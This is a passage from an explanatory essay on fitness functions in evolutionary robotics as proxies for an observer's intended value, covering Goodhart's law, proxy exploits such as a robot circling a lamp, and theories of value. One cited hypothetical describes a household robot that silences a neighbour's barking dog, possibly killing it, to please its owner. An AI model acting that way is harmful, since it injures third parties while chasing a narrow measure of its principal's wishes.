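# Fitness functions as proxies: when a measured signal can stand in for the value an observer intends

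## What a fitness function measures, and for whom

A fitness function is a rule that turns a candidate's observed performance into a number. A selection process ranks the candidates by that number and keeps some of them. Fitness functions are part of evolutionary computation, a family of methods that look for a good design by breeding many variants. Evolutionary robotics applies these methods to machines. Researchers score many candidate programs for steering a robot by what the robot does and let the better ones reproduce, instead of writing the program themselves.

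Harvey, Husbands and Cliff (1992), in *Issues in Evolutionary Robotics*, gave an early argument for evolving robot control systems instead of designing them by hand. The difficulty of designing by hand grows with the number of possible interactions between a system's parts, which rises much faster than the number of parts. They proposed using artificial evolution with a "task-oriented evaluation function", so that the better a robot does its task, the more evolution favours its control system. The designer doesn't need to know in advance how the robot will do the task, but still has to write the evaluation function, and so has to define in a formula what counts as doing the task well.

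### The evolutionary loop

The loop starts with a population of candidates. In evolutionary robotics a candidate is usually a controller, which turns sensor readings into motor commands. *Fitness functions in evolutionary robotics* (Nelson, Barlow and Doitsidis, 2008) reports that roughly 40% of the field's work used artificial neural networks and about 30% used evolvable programs. Neural networks suit the purpose because a short list of numbers, mainly connection strengths, can specify one, and a computer can easily copy and alter that list.

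The experimenter then loads each controller into a robot, real or simulated, and lets the robot run for a trial of set length. The fitness function computes a score from the record of the trial. A genetic algorithm uses the scores to select parents and produces the next generation from them through mutation, which changes some of a parent's numbers at random, and crossover, which splices together the numbers of two parents. The offspring go through the same trial, and the cycle repeats, often for many generations, until the population contains a controller that performs the task.

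Only the scoring step carries information about what the experimenter wants. The mutations are random, and physics determines what happens in the trial. Floreano and Urzelai (2000) point out in *Evolutionary Robots* that if parents were chosen purely at random, the population would drift until its members all resembled each other, apart from small random differences. They also concede that no procedure derives a fitness function from a description of the behaviour somebody wants. Researchers write one from experience, try it, and patch it.

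How well this works is hard to judge from the literature. Nelson and colleagues found that nearly all the papers they surveyed reported success, but they add that most failed attempts were probably never published. They also say that the fitness function often limits how good a controller gets. When it does, improvement usually plateaus in the later generations, when the function no longer distinguishes between the candidates.

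A fitness score also measures how a controller performed in a particular trial, and only indirectly how good the controller is. Floreano and Urzelai give the example of a robot that always starts from the same position. Its fitness quickly reaches the maximum, but the controller may fail from any other starting point.

### Mechanism, interaction and behaviour

It is easy to misdescribe what the top-scoring controller did, because ordinary language mixes up the mechanism, the interaction and the behaviour in its trial. The mechanism is the network with its connection strengths. The interaction is what happens between that network, the robot's body and this particular arena. The behaviour is what an observer says the robot did, such as heading for the lamp or getting stuck in a corner.

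In *Vehicles* (1984), a short book of thought experiments, the neurophysiologist Valentino Braitenberg showed how different mechanism and behaviour can be. One of his machines has two light sensors at the front and two motorised wheels. Each sensor is wired to the wheel on the same side, and more light makes that wheel turn faster. If there is a lamp to the left, the left wheel speeds up and the machine turns right, away from the lamp, then slows down as the light fades. A watcher would say it was afraid. If the wires are crossed, so that each sensor drives the opposite wheel, the machine turns towards the lamp and speeds up as it approaches, and the same watcher would call it aggressive. If the wires run straight but light slows the wheels, the machine turns towards the lamp, slows down as it approaches and stops in front of it, which Braitenberg called love.

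No part of these machines corresponds to fear, aggression or love. Between the frightened one and the aggressive one the only difference is where two wires end. The emotions exist, in Floreano and Urzelai's phrase, "in the eye of an external observer". (They also credit Braitenberg with being the first to suggest evolving robots artificially, in the same book.)

Pfeifer and Scheier (1998), in *Representation in Natural and Artificial Agents*, treat the general difficulty as the "frame-of-reference problem". An experiment involves an agent, an observer, a designer (often also the observer) and an environment, and a description that is right from one standpoint can be wrong from another. They therefore warn that an observer's account of a behaviour is not an account of the mechanism that produces it. They also warn that the mechanism alone never explains behaviour, which always comes from the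 agent and its environment together, and that complicated behaviour does not imply a complicated mechanism.

They borrow Herbert Simon's example of an ant crossing a beach. The ant's winding path looks clever, but given enough pebbles, a rule as simple as "if there is an obstacle on the left, turn right" (and the reverse) could produce it. An ant a hundred times bigger following the same rule would walk more or less straight.

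They report the same thing in real robots. Small robots called Didabots drove around an arena of scattered styrofoam cubes, and after about twenty minutes the cubes stood along the wall or in a few clusters. A visitor would have said the robots were tidying up. Their controllers contained only the ant's rule, with no mechanism for clustering and no representation of a cube. If the sensors are moved to the front of the body and the rule is left unchanged, the robot avoids the cubes most of the time.

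A fitness function nearly always scores behaviour rather than the mechanism that produces it. In one exception that Floreano and Urzelai mention, Lewis and Fagg at first scored the oscillations inside a walking robot's controller, which they could do only because they already knew which oscillations make a robot walk. Harvey and colleagues considered it an advantage of evolution that one can judge how good a behaviour is without analysing what causes it. But this also means that very different mechanisms can earn the same score. In work that Floreano and Urzelai describe, Orazio Miglino and Henrik Lund evolved robots in the conditions that ethologists had used to test how rats find a remembered place. The robots matched the rats' performance with simple sequences of movements that happened to fit the layout of long and short walls, without the complex cognition that researchers commonly attribute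 to the rats. Floreano and Urzelai caution that this does not show that rats do the same. A score from that arena could not distinguish the two ways of navigating, though the difference might matter a great deal in a room of another shape.

A fitness function also scores behaviour from somebody's point of view. In *Embodied Cognitive Science*, a chapter of their textbook *Understanding Intelligence*, Pfeifer and Scheier argue that animals have no tasks. They call a task an "observer-based attribution", meaning an observer's summary of what the animal's behaviour brings about. The observer even decides how to divide behaviour into units. A friend leaving a cafeteria can be described as going to class, avoiding a chair or moving his left leg forward, and they call the choice between these descriptions "largely arbitrary".

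A robot has a task only because a designer has one in mind for it, and the designer can be wrong about what that task is. The chapter's example is a robot that mows a soccer field. The designer wants short grass, but equates the task with mowing because no other way to get short grass comes to mind. If the fitness function then rewarded mowing, a robot could score as well by going over a strip it had just cut as by cutting a new one.

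### A robot that should find a light

The same slip can occur in phototaxis, a simple task in which a robot has to identify a light source and move towards it. Nelson and colleagues call the task well studied and representative of the complexity of much work in the field. The typical robot is between 5 and 20 centimetres across and steers by turning its two wheels at different speeds. It carries a few infrared sensors and light detectors, and its arena may fit on a desk.

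Suppose an observer wants such a robot to find the light and stay there. No instrument in the arena measures this directly, but an overhead camera tracks the robot's distance from the lamp, so the observer scores average closeness. If d is the distance at a given moment and D is the greatest distance the arena allows, closeness at that moment is 1 − d/D, and the fitness function returns the average of this over the trial. A robot that sat at the lamp for the whole trial would score 1, and one that stayed at the farthest possible point would score 0.

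This choice is sensible because it needs no judgement call during the trial, it rewards a controller that gets halfway more than one that spins on the spot, and a robot that finds the light early and stays there scores close to the maximum. But a robot with a high score may not have found the light and stayed there.

### Goodhart's law

The standard name for this worry is Goodhart's law, after Charles Goodhart, an economist and a chief adviser to the Bank of England. In *Problems of monetary management*, a paper on British monetary policy, Goodhart (1975) wrote that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it ...". Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) give this as the original formulation in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, before they sort the failures into kinds.

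Steele (1999), in *What is Goodhart's Law?*, stresses that the law concerns significant relationships rather than flukes in the data, but that these relationships depend heavily on the institutions in place when the data was collected. In the monetary case, according to an explanation that McIntyre (2000) quotes, the relationship fails because financial institutions can easily invent new types of asset. If a central bank notices that some quantity of money moves with the thing it cares about and starts to restrict that quantity, banks have a reason to do their business in something outside the definition, and the old relationship breaks down.

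The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, not Goodhart, wrote the better-known sentence, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". It appears in *'Improving ratings'* (Strathern, 1997), which is about audit in British universities. She took the law from *The ‘awful idea of accountability’* (Hoskin, 1996), where Hoskin had put it as "every measure which becomes a target becomes a bad measure".

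Strathern's popular version of Goodhart's law is easier to remember than the original, but it makes a stronger claim. Goodhart wrote that a relationship between quantities tends to break down under pressure, while Strathern's wording implies that any measure used as a target is already a bad one. Goodhart's version is more useful for designing a fitness function because it leaves room to ask which relationships break and under how much pressure.

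Neither version of the law was written with robots in mind. Banks have interests and respond to the rule, but a controller in an evolving population has no access to its score and no stake in it. The relationship between the score and the intended value can still collapse without anyone gaming the score, because mutation keeps producing variants and selection keeps those that score well, however they do so.

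The pressure on a fitness function's signal begins when the measurements are used to decide which controllers reproduce. An overhead camera could log the closeness of a thousand robots without changing what closeness indicates. McIntyre compares the law to Heisenberg's uncertainty principle on the ground that measuring a system usually disturbs it, which misplaces the problem for a fitness function.

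### Intended value, measured signal and discrepancy

Some notation makes the problem easier to handle. Let G be the intended value: what the observer wants the selected candidates to achieve, whether or not anyone can measure it. Let M be the measured signal, or proxy: the quantity that the fitness function actually computes and that selection acts on. The discrepancy, ξ (the Greek letter xi), is the difference between them, so that

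G = M + ξ.

The equation holds by definition once G and M are on the same scale, so the only empirical content is how ξ varies between candidates.

In an invented trial lasting 100 seconds, the robot can be at most 2 metres from the lamp. Robot A searches for 60 seconds at an average distance of 1 metre, then finds the lamp and parks against it for the remaining 40 seconds. Its score is M = 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.70. Robot B searches for only 10 seconds, also at an average distance of 1 metre, then circles the lamp at 40 centimetres until the trial ends, without ever reaching it. Its score is M = 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.77.

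The observer wanted a robot that finds the light and stays there, and might give A the maximum score, G = 1, and B perhaps 0.2 for coming near it. Then ξ is +0.30 for A and −0.57 for B, but selection on M ranks B above A. B's circling is an exploit, meaning behaviour that scores highly on the measure without delivering the intended value.

If ξ had been the same for both robots, it would not have affected their ranking, however large it was, because adding a constant to every score preserves their order. A ξ that differs between candidates can change the ranking. A candidate can have a high M because its G is high or because its ξ is far below zero, and M alone can't distinguish the two cases.

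In a first generation of random controllers this may hardly matter. Most of them spin or run into walls, and one that gets near the lamp probably headed for it, so closeness is fair evidence of the behaviour the observer wants. Fifty generations later, every surviving controller gets near the lamp. The remaining differences in M might then come mostly from things like B's circle, and the evidence that justified the choice of measure came from the first generation, which has since been replaced.

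In the example, we also assumed that the observer's wish is the one that counts. Staying at the lamp is good by the observer's standard, but it may be bad for the robot's battery. If the designer also builds in a judge, a component that signals good or bad to the robot's own learning, someone has to decide what that signal should represent. For any such measure M, we should therefore ask whose value it is meant to track and whether it still tracks that value after selection.

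## Deciding whose value counts: the world's, the subject's or the observer's

A single-celled alga swims towards light, like the robot in the last section, and a camera could score it in the same way, by its average closeness to the lamp. Unlike the robot, though, the alga makes its food from light and starves in the dark. If the highest-scoring algae crowded so close to the lamp that they bleached and died, we could say that the score had gone wrong, even if the experimenter wanted them to crowd there. It is hard to see what the same complaint would mean for the robot, which is no worse off in a dark corner than under the lamp.

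The last section defined G, the intended value, as what the observer wants, which already assumes that the observer's value is the one that counts. In the alga's case, there seems to be another value that the score can fail to track. It might be a fact about what is good for algae in general, or it might depend on what keeps this particular alga alive. These two standards usually agree with each other and with the observer's wishes, so the cases that test them are the unusual ones where they differ.

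### Good for a kind of creature

The simplest version of the first answer lists things that are good for most animals, such as oxygen, food, water and light, whatever the animals or anyone else may think. Di Paolo, Rohde and De Jaegher (2007), in *Horizons for the Enactive Mind*, raise this as an obvious objection to their own theory of value, and they don't deny that such norms hold across a species. On this view, a measured signal is wrong if it gives a high score to a state that is bad for that kind of animal. For example, an aquarium keeper who scores water by its clarity will give full marks to chlorinated tap water, which can kill the fish.

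A list doesn't explain why anything is on it, so it doesn't help with a creature nobody has studied. The best-known explanation that depends neither on anyone's opinion nor on the creature's present state is historical. Millikan (1989), in *In Defense of Proper Functions*, defends a definition of function she first gave in a 1984 book. What a thing is for depends on what earlier things of its type did that explains why it is there now. In the example from *A Proper Understanding of Millikan*, the heart's function is to pump blood because our ancestors' hearts pumped blood, which helped our ancestors survive and reproduce, and this is why we have hearts. Hearts also make a thumping noise, but the noise did nothing to keep hearts in existence, so it isn't their function.

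Millikan's main argument for defining function by history is that a thing can be unable to do what it is for. A heart with a ruined valve may be unable to pump. If its function were whatever it is now disposed to do, pumping would not be its function, and we would have no grounds for calling it defective. Millikan makes the same point about the products of a device, which may be unable to do their job if the device works under abnormal conditions, but still have that job. Physicians knew the heart's function long before anyone had heard of natural selection, but this is no objection, because she is offering a theoretical definition and not an analysis of what people ordinarily mean by "function".

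Applying the definition to evolved controllers, which also have a selection history, gives an awkward result. Robot B in the last section circled the lamp at 40 centimetres and outscored robot A, which parked against it. If B's descendants circle, they do so because circling scored well in earlier generations, so circling is the function of the connections that produce it, and B is working properly. The definition lets us call a damaged descendant that can no longer circle malfunctioning, but it gives us no way to say that selection favoured the wrong behaviour. A defender of Millikan could answer that the experimenter is also part of the history, and that the controller derives its function from the purpose for which the experimenter ran the selection. That may be right, but it makes the function depend on the observer's purpose.

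Barandiaran (2004) raises two other objections in *Adaptive Behaviour, Autonomy and Value systems*. He grants that selection history supplies a standard that doesn't depend on an observer's interpretation, and that it is meant to pick out one function from the indefinitely many that someone could read into a behaviour. But he argues that this history plays no causal role in what an animal does now, because the animal has no access to its evolutionary past and is moved by its present mechanism. He also argues that history can't account for new functions. If an experimenter swaps a simulated robot's left and right sensors and the robot comes to approach a light again, it is doing something useful, although selection never favoured that adjustment in its ancestors.

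The complaint about causes is weaker than it looks. A forged banknote could match a genuine one in every present property and still be a forgery because of who printed it, even though the printer's identity does not act on the paper. Similarly, a heart's history can determine what would count as failure, while physiology explains what makes it beat.

New functions are a more serious problem, and some philosophers have responded by broadening the kind of history that can give a trait its function. According to Roloff's *The Indispensability of Relational, Adapted, and Derived Proper Functions*, Justin Garson's version of the theory allows functions to come from differential retention within a population as well as from differential reproduction. Connections in a growing brain that persist because of what they do, while others wither, might then acquire functions within one lifetime. Roloff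 traces the demand for this change to the "impression" that Millikan's original theory cannot assign new functions to traits that arise during an individual's life.

### Built-in values and the poison mutation

In cognitive science the appeal to history often takes a more mechanical form. In this form, evolution has built fixed values into the animal through its genes, and the animal uses them to judge whatever it meets in its lifetime. Di Paolo and colleagues reject this view, partly because of a thought experiment about a mutation.

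Suppose that some structure inside an animal is solely responsible for its values, and that the genes for this structure amount to the rule "food is good". A mutation could presumably change the rule to "poison is good". If the structure alone determines what is valuable, poison would then be good for the mutant in the same sense that food was good for its parents, even though the poison would kill it. Di Paolo and colleagues find this conclusion strange and reject the premise. Poison is bad because of what it does to the whole organism. A mutation can make a substance good only by changing the organism so that it thrives on the substance, which would then be food rather than poison.

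The argument works against anyone who identifies value with the output of an internal mechanism, but I doubt that it works against accounts based on selection history. No ancestor of the mutant survived by seeking poison, so by Millikan's definition the mutant's mechanism is malfunctioning, as most people would also say. A believer in built-in values could retreat to a similar position and treat the genes as carrying a prediction of what will be good, based on the ancestors' experience. But a prediction can be false, and whether it is false must depend on something other than the mechanism that produces it.

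A second case is harder for both of them. Over the course of a disease, a patient takes larger and larger doses of a drug. In the end he survives doses that would kill the average person, and his metabolism relies on the drug so heavily that stopping it would kill him. Nothing in the history of the species has changed, and neither has the list of what is good for human beings. Di Paolo and colleagues conclude that the drug's new value depends on the kind of system the patient has become. (A signal inside the body can also come to indicate something different when the body changes, which they call semantic drift.)

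A monitor that scored blood samples by the rule that less of the drug is better would be sensible for most people, but it would give its best score to a drug level that would kill him. Someone who prefers the historical account might reply that the body's ability to adjust to foreign substances has its own selection history, and that his dependence is a by-product. That could explain how he became dependent, but not which dose is good for him today. We could also rescue the list by narrowing the kind from human beings to patients who depend on this drug. But if we keep narrowing it to fit the facts, we end up with a kind that has one member, and we are then asking what is good for an individual.

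Di Paolo and colleagues also cite Paul Bach-y-Rita's experiments of the 1960s, in which people who had lost their sight learned to perceive visually through a camera that relayed its image to stimulators on the skin. They ask what built-in mechanism could have given tickling the meaning of patterns of light. This is a good question about perception, but it is less relevant to what is good or bad for the perceiver.

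### What keeps an individual going

Di Paolo and colleagues define a situation's value by how far it helps or threatens the viability of a "self-sustaining and precarious process that generates an identity". They work in the enactive approach, a school in cognitive science that took shape with the 1991 book *The Embodied Mind* and treats cognition as part of what living bodies do to keep themselves going.

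The main example of such a process is a living cell. Its chemical reactions produce the molecules and membrane that make those reactions possible. Every process in this network depends on others in it, which makes the cell self-sustaining. The cell is precarious because it falls apart if the activity stops, and it generates an identity because the activity keeps it distinct from its surroundings. The biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela called this autopoiesis, or self-production. An encounter is good for the cell if it helps autopoiesis continue and bad if it hinders it.

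Under this definition, a signal can be wrong even without an observer. Di Paolo and colleagues give the example of a bacterium that lives on sugar, senses where there is more of it and swims there. The bacterium will also swim up a gradient of saccharine, which doesn't feed it. Here M is what the bacterium senses, and it no longer matches the effect on the bacterium's metabolism, so the bacterium is worse off whether or not anyone is observing it.

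Di Paolo and colleagues use the case to argue that a cell can't be deceived if it is merely robust, meaning that it survives small disturbances without doing anything about them. To be deceived, an organism must monitor its own condition, detect tendencies that lead towards the limit of survival, and act against them. Such an organism responds to signs of what it needs, and those signs can occur when what it needs is absent.

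Barandiaran arrives at a similar position and gives it a mathematical form. He takes the function of a process to be its contribution to self-maintenance. An agent has essential variables, such as energy and temperature, which have to stay within limits. (He takes this notion from the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby.) If V is the region in which the agent is viable, the agent is autonomous when every state in V leads to another state in V. A process has an adaptive function if it keeps the essential variables inside V. Some of these variables run down, and the agent can't restore them from within. For energy e, a simple version is

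de/dt = i(t) − k,

where k is a constant rate of loss and i(t) is what the environment supplies at time t. An overheating animal can sweat, which lowers its temperature directly, but if that isn't enough it has to go and find shade. Walking towards the shade then has an adaptive function, which Barandiaran writes as reducing the distance to the shade until it reaches zero.

Suppose the light-seeking robot runs on solar cells. Its battery starts with 40 units of charge and drains at 1 unit per second. The cells supply 0.3 units per second while the robot searches, at an average of 1 metre from the lamp, and 2 units per second at 40 centimetres. Robot A needs 60 seconds to find the lamp, but it loses a net 0.7 units per second, so its battery goes flat after 57 seconds. Robot B reaches its circle after 10 seconds with 33 units left and recharges from then on. If staying charged is what matters,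 B is the better robot and its circling isn't an exploit, even though the observer in the last section rated A far above B.

Something similar happened in Barandiaran's own simulations. He evolved agents on an open plane with two food sources, each of which could be nourishing or poisonous, and an agent had to keep its energy above zero. One type of agent didn't distinguish food from poison until it reached the source. It looped between the two sources, running straight through the poison, until it found nourishing food, whose taste kept it there until the food was gone. This behaviour kept the agent's energy up, so by that standard it did nothing wrong, but Barandiaran had wanted more selective behaviour and suggests changing the environment so that approaching both kinds is no longer a successful strategy.

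A robot with a flat battery is still a robot and works again once somebody charges it, whereas a starved animal stays dead. Barandiaran's definitions, which he warns are simplified, don't capture this difference. Any system whose variables stay inside V satisfies them, and for a robot the experimenter chooses V. Di Paolo and colleagues set a stricter test. If a designer has fully specified a system's identity and the system can't regenerate itself by its own activity, it can only follow its design, however lifelike it looks. By this test, nothing is good or bad for the solar robot itself, although it has a number that its designer cares about.

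### Values that do nothing for survival

Many things matter to people without helping them stay alive. Andreas Weber, who worked with Varela on deriving purposes from autopoiesis, seems to hold that everything of value to an organism reduces to metabolic value. Di Paolo and colleagues, who read him this way, disagree and give smoking as a counterexample. Metabolism may explain how addiction works, but smoking isn't about survival in the way breathing is.

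Processes other than metabolism may generate values too. Varela treated the immune system and the nervous system as having identities of their own, and acknowledged that a person's social and linguistic life might have another. A smoking habit arguably has the right form as well, since each cigarette helps produce the craving for the next and the habit fades if the smoker stops for long enough. If so, smoking would be good for the habit even though it is bad for the lungs.

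But if we can postulate a self-sustaining process wherever somebody values something, the definition no longer rules anything out. Di Paolo and colleagues leave open which processes qualify and whether genuine value requires a living organism.

If one organism has several such processes, they can conflict. In an autoimmune disease, the body attacks itself, to the person's dismay. The body of someone who has tried to end their life still fights to survive. Di Paolo and colleagues raise both cases and admit that they don't know how different kinds of value combine into a single self. This is a practical gap for anyone who has to build a measure. A hospital may find that a patient's heart and kidneys are doing better under a treatment that the patient finds unbearable. The enactive definition can help identify what the readings should track, but it doesn't provide weights for combining them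 or for balancing them against the patient's wishes.

In *The Normative Turn in Enactive Theory*, Barrett finds a problem even when only one process is involved. He argues that enactive norms, as their proponents explicitly define them, are purely "proscriptive": departures from viability are bad, but no viable state is better than another. Yet most people think an evening spent playing music is better than one spent staring at a wall, though both are equally survivable. Barrett doubts that the value of mere persistence can account for creativity and enjoyment. Growth also becomes a matter of luck, since an organism that restores itself only happens to end up better organised than before. He sees no easy fix, because a positive norm that goes beyond persistence seems to conflict with the enactive principle of autonomy.

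If a fitness function returns 1 for a candidate that stays inside V and 0 for one that doesn't, then once every candidate survives they all tie, and selection can't favour any of them. Di Paolo and colleagues could reply that their definition concerns the extent of an effect, and that a sense-making organism notices when it is drifting towards the edge of viability. On that view, we could rank states by their distance from the edge. This would break the ties, but it would give the highest score to the safest life, which needn't include any music.

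### What somebody wanted

If a machine has nothing at stake, the only value left to judge it by is the purpose of whoever made it or uses it. A mower that leaves the grass long fails the person who wanted it short, but doesn't harm itself. If nobody had wanted short grass, nothing would be wrong with the lawn. The score is therefore wrong when it ranks the candidates differently from how the observer would after learning what they did.

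Barandiaran considers a theory of function defective if it depends on an observer, because observers can read many functions into the same behaviour. That is a good reason not to explain a bacterium's swimming by what a microbiologist would like it to do. It is a much weaker reason not to judge a tool by its user's purpose, because the user doesn't have to infer that purpose from the tool's behaviour.

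"Observer" can mean either the person who wants something from a robot or the person who is only trying to explain it. Rolf and Crook, in *What if*, distinguish three things people may mean by a robot's goal. If the robot bakes a cake, the goal might be the actual cake, a representation in the robot that steers its behaviour, or the cake an onlooker has in mind when explaining what the robot is doing. These roughly match world, subject and observer, although Rolf and Crook are asking what a goal is, not whose value counts. The onlooker's explanation may be correct even if nobody asked for a cake. Someone watching robot B could fairly say that its goal is to keep 40 centimetres from the lamp, but that would not show whether B does what the experimenter wanted.

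It also matters which people's wishes count. Rolf and Crook imagine a household robot that sees that its owner is annoyed by a neighbour's barking dog. To please the owner, it silences the dog, possibly injuring or killing it. If the robot scored itself by how little barking its owner heard, it would get a perfect score, though the owner presumably didn't want the dog harmed and the neighbour certainly didn't. Rolf and Crook worry that an ethical system fixed in advance may reflect the designers' preferences more than those of the people affected by the robot's actions. They propose that robots learn from social acceptance instead, but concede that such robots could pick up unethical conduct from their surroundings, as people do.

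### Whether observers can be wrong about what they want

Observers can probably be mistaken about G, which would be impossible if G were simply whatever they said it was. For example, if the soccer-field designer in the last section watched the robot mow one strip over and over, they would realise that mowing wasn't quite what they wanted.

One proposal about human values generalises this. People often talk as if they could discover their own values, as in "I thought I wanted to be a lawyer, but that was really my parents' idea." Facts about how the world is don't settle how it ought to be, so it is puzzling where the evidence for such a discovery could come from. The proposal is that it comes largely from reward, meaning signals such as pleasure and disgust that the brain generates in response to what happens. On this view, reward is evidence about what a person values but doesn't constitute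 it, much as a thermometer reading is evidence about the temperature.

Whether reward constitutes value or is evidence of it matters when the signal has another explanation. Suppose someone enjoys an unfamiliar dish, then hears that it is ant larvae and feels sick. If reward constituted value, the dish would have lost its value for them at that moment. If reward is evidence, they can ask what caused the disgust. They know that the thought of eating any insect would disgust them, so the reaction is weak evidence about whether they value this dish, and they may keep eating. A smoker who says "I enjoy it, but that's just the nicotine" reasons the same way.

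Critics have questioned what the evidence is about. Someone who tries a dish and dislikes it has arguably learned something about the dish and nothing about their values. Someone who gives up a teenage ideal may have changed their values rather than discovered ones they held all along. Two people with the same history of rewards could also disagree about which rewards to treat as errors. One might regard a craving as a malfunction and the other as part of what they care about, and it isn't clear that more evidence could settle the disagreement. The proposal's defenders accept some of this. They claim only that people reason as though they had real values to learn about, and leave open whether such values exist. They add that a quantity inferred from data can be useful even if the data never fully determine it.

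That modest version is enough for judging a fitness function. If the experimenter stops using the camera and rates each trial by eye, the rating is closer to what they want than average distance was, but it is still a measured signal. The experimenter may be tired or may favor a robot that moves gracefully, and they can later disagree with their own ratings.

### What the designer has to track

Whoever writes the measure has a different job depending on where value lies.

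| Where value lies | What the signal must track | What counts as an error |
|---|---|---|
| World: the kind of creature | States that are good for creatures of that kind | A high score for a state that harms them, whatever anyone thinks of it |
| World: selection history | Whatever earlier items of the type did that explains why the type still exists | A high score for an item that fails to do this |
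| Subject | The effect of a situation on the viability of a self-sustaining process | A high score for a situation that threatens the process |
| Observer | What the observer wants, after reflection | A ranking that the observer would reject on learning what the candidates did |

A designer who relies on norms for a kind can look them up and use the same measure for many individuals, but has to check that each individual is typical. If selection history sets the standard, the designer has to find out what the trait was selected for and whether it can still do that in present conditions. A designer who tracks a subject's viability has to find out which variables that viability depends on, and check again as the subject changes. Barandiaran recommends fitness functions based on essential variables to researchers who study how adaptive behaviour arises, but sees no need for them when the aim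 is only to relate a mechanism to a particular behaviour. He found them hard to use, because he had to balance the food's quality and distance against the rate of energy loss so that survival was neither trivial nor impossible. A designer who serves an observer has to decide which observer, and then show them what the high-scoring candidates did.

An observer can also want what is good for a subject. Suppose an engineer evolves a controller for a pump that gives the drug-dependent patient his medicine. If the fitness score used the general population's safe range for the drug, selection would favour controllers that withheld it and killed him. If the score depended only on whether he survived, a controller that kept him dependent for life would score as well as any other. His doctor wants to reduce the dose slowly until he no longer needs the drug, so a controller can fail by harming the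 patient or by leaving him dependent. The engineer therefore has to measure the patient's condition as well as the dose. The light-seeking robot has no such condition to protect, so its designer only has to find out what the observer wants.

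## Choosing what to measure

Suppose the observer has told the designer exactly what the light-seeking robot should do, which is to find the lamp and stay there. The designer still has to choose what to record. During a trial, they could log the wheel commands, the readings from the robot's light detectors, or its distance from the lamp on the overhead camera. Or they could check only once, at the end, whether the robot is at the lamp. Each choice gives a different M for the same G, and selection may keep different robots under each.

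Floreano and Urzelai describe fitness functions with a framework they call fitness space. It places each function along three dimensions: functional to behavioural, explicit to implicit, and external to internal. This helps a designer compare fitness functions.

### Causes or effects, many terms or few

A functional score measures the causes of a behaviour, and a behavioural score measures its effects. For a walking robot, Lewis and Fagg used a functional score based on the oscillations in its controller; a behavioural score could instead measure the distance the robot covers. The functional score gives the closest match to the gait the designer has in mind, but only while the robot's body and surroundings stay the same. If a wheeled robot starts to veer because one wheel has worn down, its controller's signals may still score perfectly. Under a behavioural score, selection favours controllers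 that compensate for worn or faulty parts, but a robot meant to walk may crawl instead.

The explicit–implicit dimension concerns how many constraints the designer imposes, and the number of terms in the formula is a rough indicator. At the implicit end, a researcher might let simulated creatures reproduce whenever their energy passes a threshold, and reward nothing else. At the explicit end, the formula might reward the food gathered, the distance kept from predators and the ability to recognise other members of the species. Engineers tend to add terms to steer the outcome. Floreano and Urzelai warn that this quickly becomes unmanageable, since someone has to decide how to weight the terms and whether to add or multiply them. More terms can also create more local optima, where every small change to a controller lowers its score even though larger changes could produce a much better one.

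A fitness function with few terms gives the designer less control over how a robot earns its score. In *Implicit Fitness Functions for Evolving a Drawing Robot*, Bird, Husbands and colleagues simulated a small wheeled robot with a pen and a sensor that detected lines on the floor. They rewarded it for raising or lowering the pen shortly after the line sensor changed state, and didn't specify what it should draw. Middling robots followed a wall into a corner and shuttled back and forth over a single mark, moving the pen at the right moments. The best robots drew a line right round the arena beside the wall, then made marks next to it on their second lap. The robots turned away from the walls and drew in the middle only when the score also included how much of the arena they had marked.

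Bird and colleagues then tried another implicit score. They scattered small pieces of "food" on the floor, gave a point for each piece a drawn line crossed, and made the robot use up energy while its pen was down. The best robots drew sweeping curves, spaced slightly more than one piece of food apart, which covered the area without crossing the same piece twice. This score didn't include curves or spacing either, but the food and the energy limit made systematic drawing worthwhile. Bird and colleagues prefer implicit scores because they study creativity and want the robot to be as autonomous as possible. Someone who needs a particular drawing has less reason to prefer implicit scores.

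### What only an observer can see

A component of a score is internal if the robot can measure it for itself and external if it can't. The robot's exact distance from the lamp is external, because finding it takes a camera or a positioning system. Its battery level and the readings of its light detectors are internal. In a simulation, the programmer can read every quantity directly, so the difference is only formal and is easy to overlook until somebody wants to run the same evolution on a real robot.

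External scores are popular because they can be precise, and because people find it easier to describe the behavior they want from an outside observer's viewpoint. But they require special equipment, and evolution has to stop wherever that equipment isn't available. Floreano and Urzelai advise against them for anyone who plans to start evolution in simulation and continue it on a physical robot.

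An external score may also reward behaviour that the robot's sensors can't guide. Suppose the light detectors reach their maximum reading 30 centimetres from the lamp. A score based on the camera will still rank robots by their distance from the lamp within those last 30 centimetres. No controller can steer by differences in light that its detectors don't register, so that part of the ranking may be mostly luck.

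An internal score avoids this problem but has its own. If the designer scores robots by the average reading of their light detectors instead of by camera, a robot that parks in a patch of sunlight may outscore one that finds the lamp. If the detectors point sideways, a robot directly under the lamp may even get a lower reading than one 20 centimetres away. The value that counts is still the observer's, even when the instrument is on the robot.

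Floreano and Urzelai draw their evidence on this dimension from robots that evolved as predators and prey. Both scores were internal, because the robots' own clocks timed how long the predator took to touch the prey. A longer time raised the prey's score and lowered the predator's. Earlier simulations by Dave Cliff and Geoffrey Miller had used an external score, the distance between the two animals. To compare the measures, the researchers evolved robots in simulation on the time score and then measured the best ones by distance as well.

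Almost all the best prey did equally well on both measures. The predators were good at catching prey, but they all scored very low on distance because they didn't chase. Some waited beside a wall "like a spider", while others attacked only when the prey was in a certain position and moving in a certain direction. The prey could move faster than the predator, so a predator that tried to stay close to it would usually fail.

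The test shows that a distance score would have rejected successful hunters. It is weaker evidence for internal scores in general, because an overhead camera could also have timed the first contact. The mistake was to assume that a good hunter stays near its prey, and a designer could build the same assumption into an internal score by giving the predator a range sensor. Floreano and Urzelai accept that internal scores don't always constrain evolution less, and conclude only that engineers should reconsider assumptions that come from watching from outside.

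They also compare two imaginary scores for a legged robot that differ on all three dimensions:

f₁ = 2a + bd

f₂ = c + d

Here *a* rewards the leg controller for oscillating at a chosen frequency, *b* is the distance covered, *c* is the current going to the motors, and *d* is highest when a bump sensor under the belly doesn't touch the floor. The first score can produce an efficient gait, but the designer must know the right frequency and have a device for measuring distance, and evolution may need a larger population and more generations. The second works on many different robots without extra equipment, but a robot can score very well by keeping its belly up and its legs moving, even if it doesn't cover much ground.

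### How much of the answer the designer puts in

Nelson and colleagues classify fitness functions by how much the designer must know about the solution before writing the function. They call this a priori knowledge and distinguish seven classes.

| Class | What earns a high score | Prior knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Giving the known correct output for each input | Very high |
| Behavioural | Acting in the ways the designer expects to solve the task | High |
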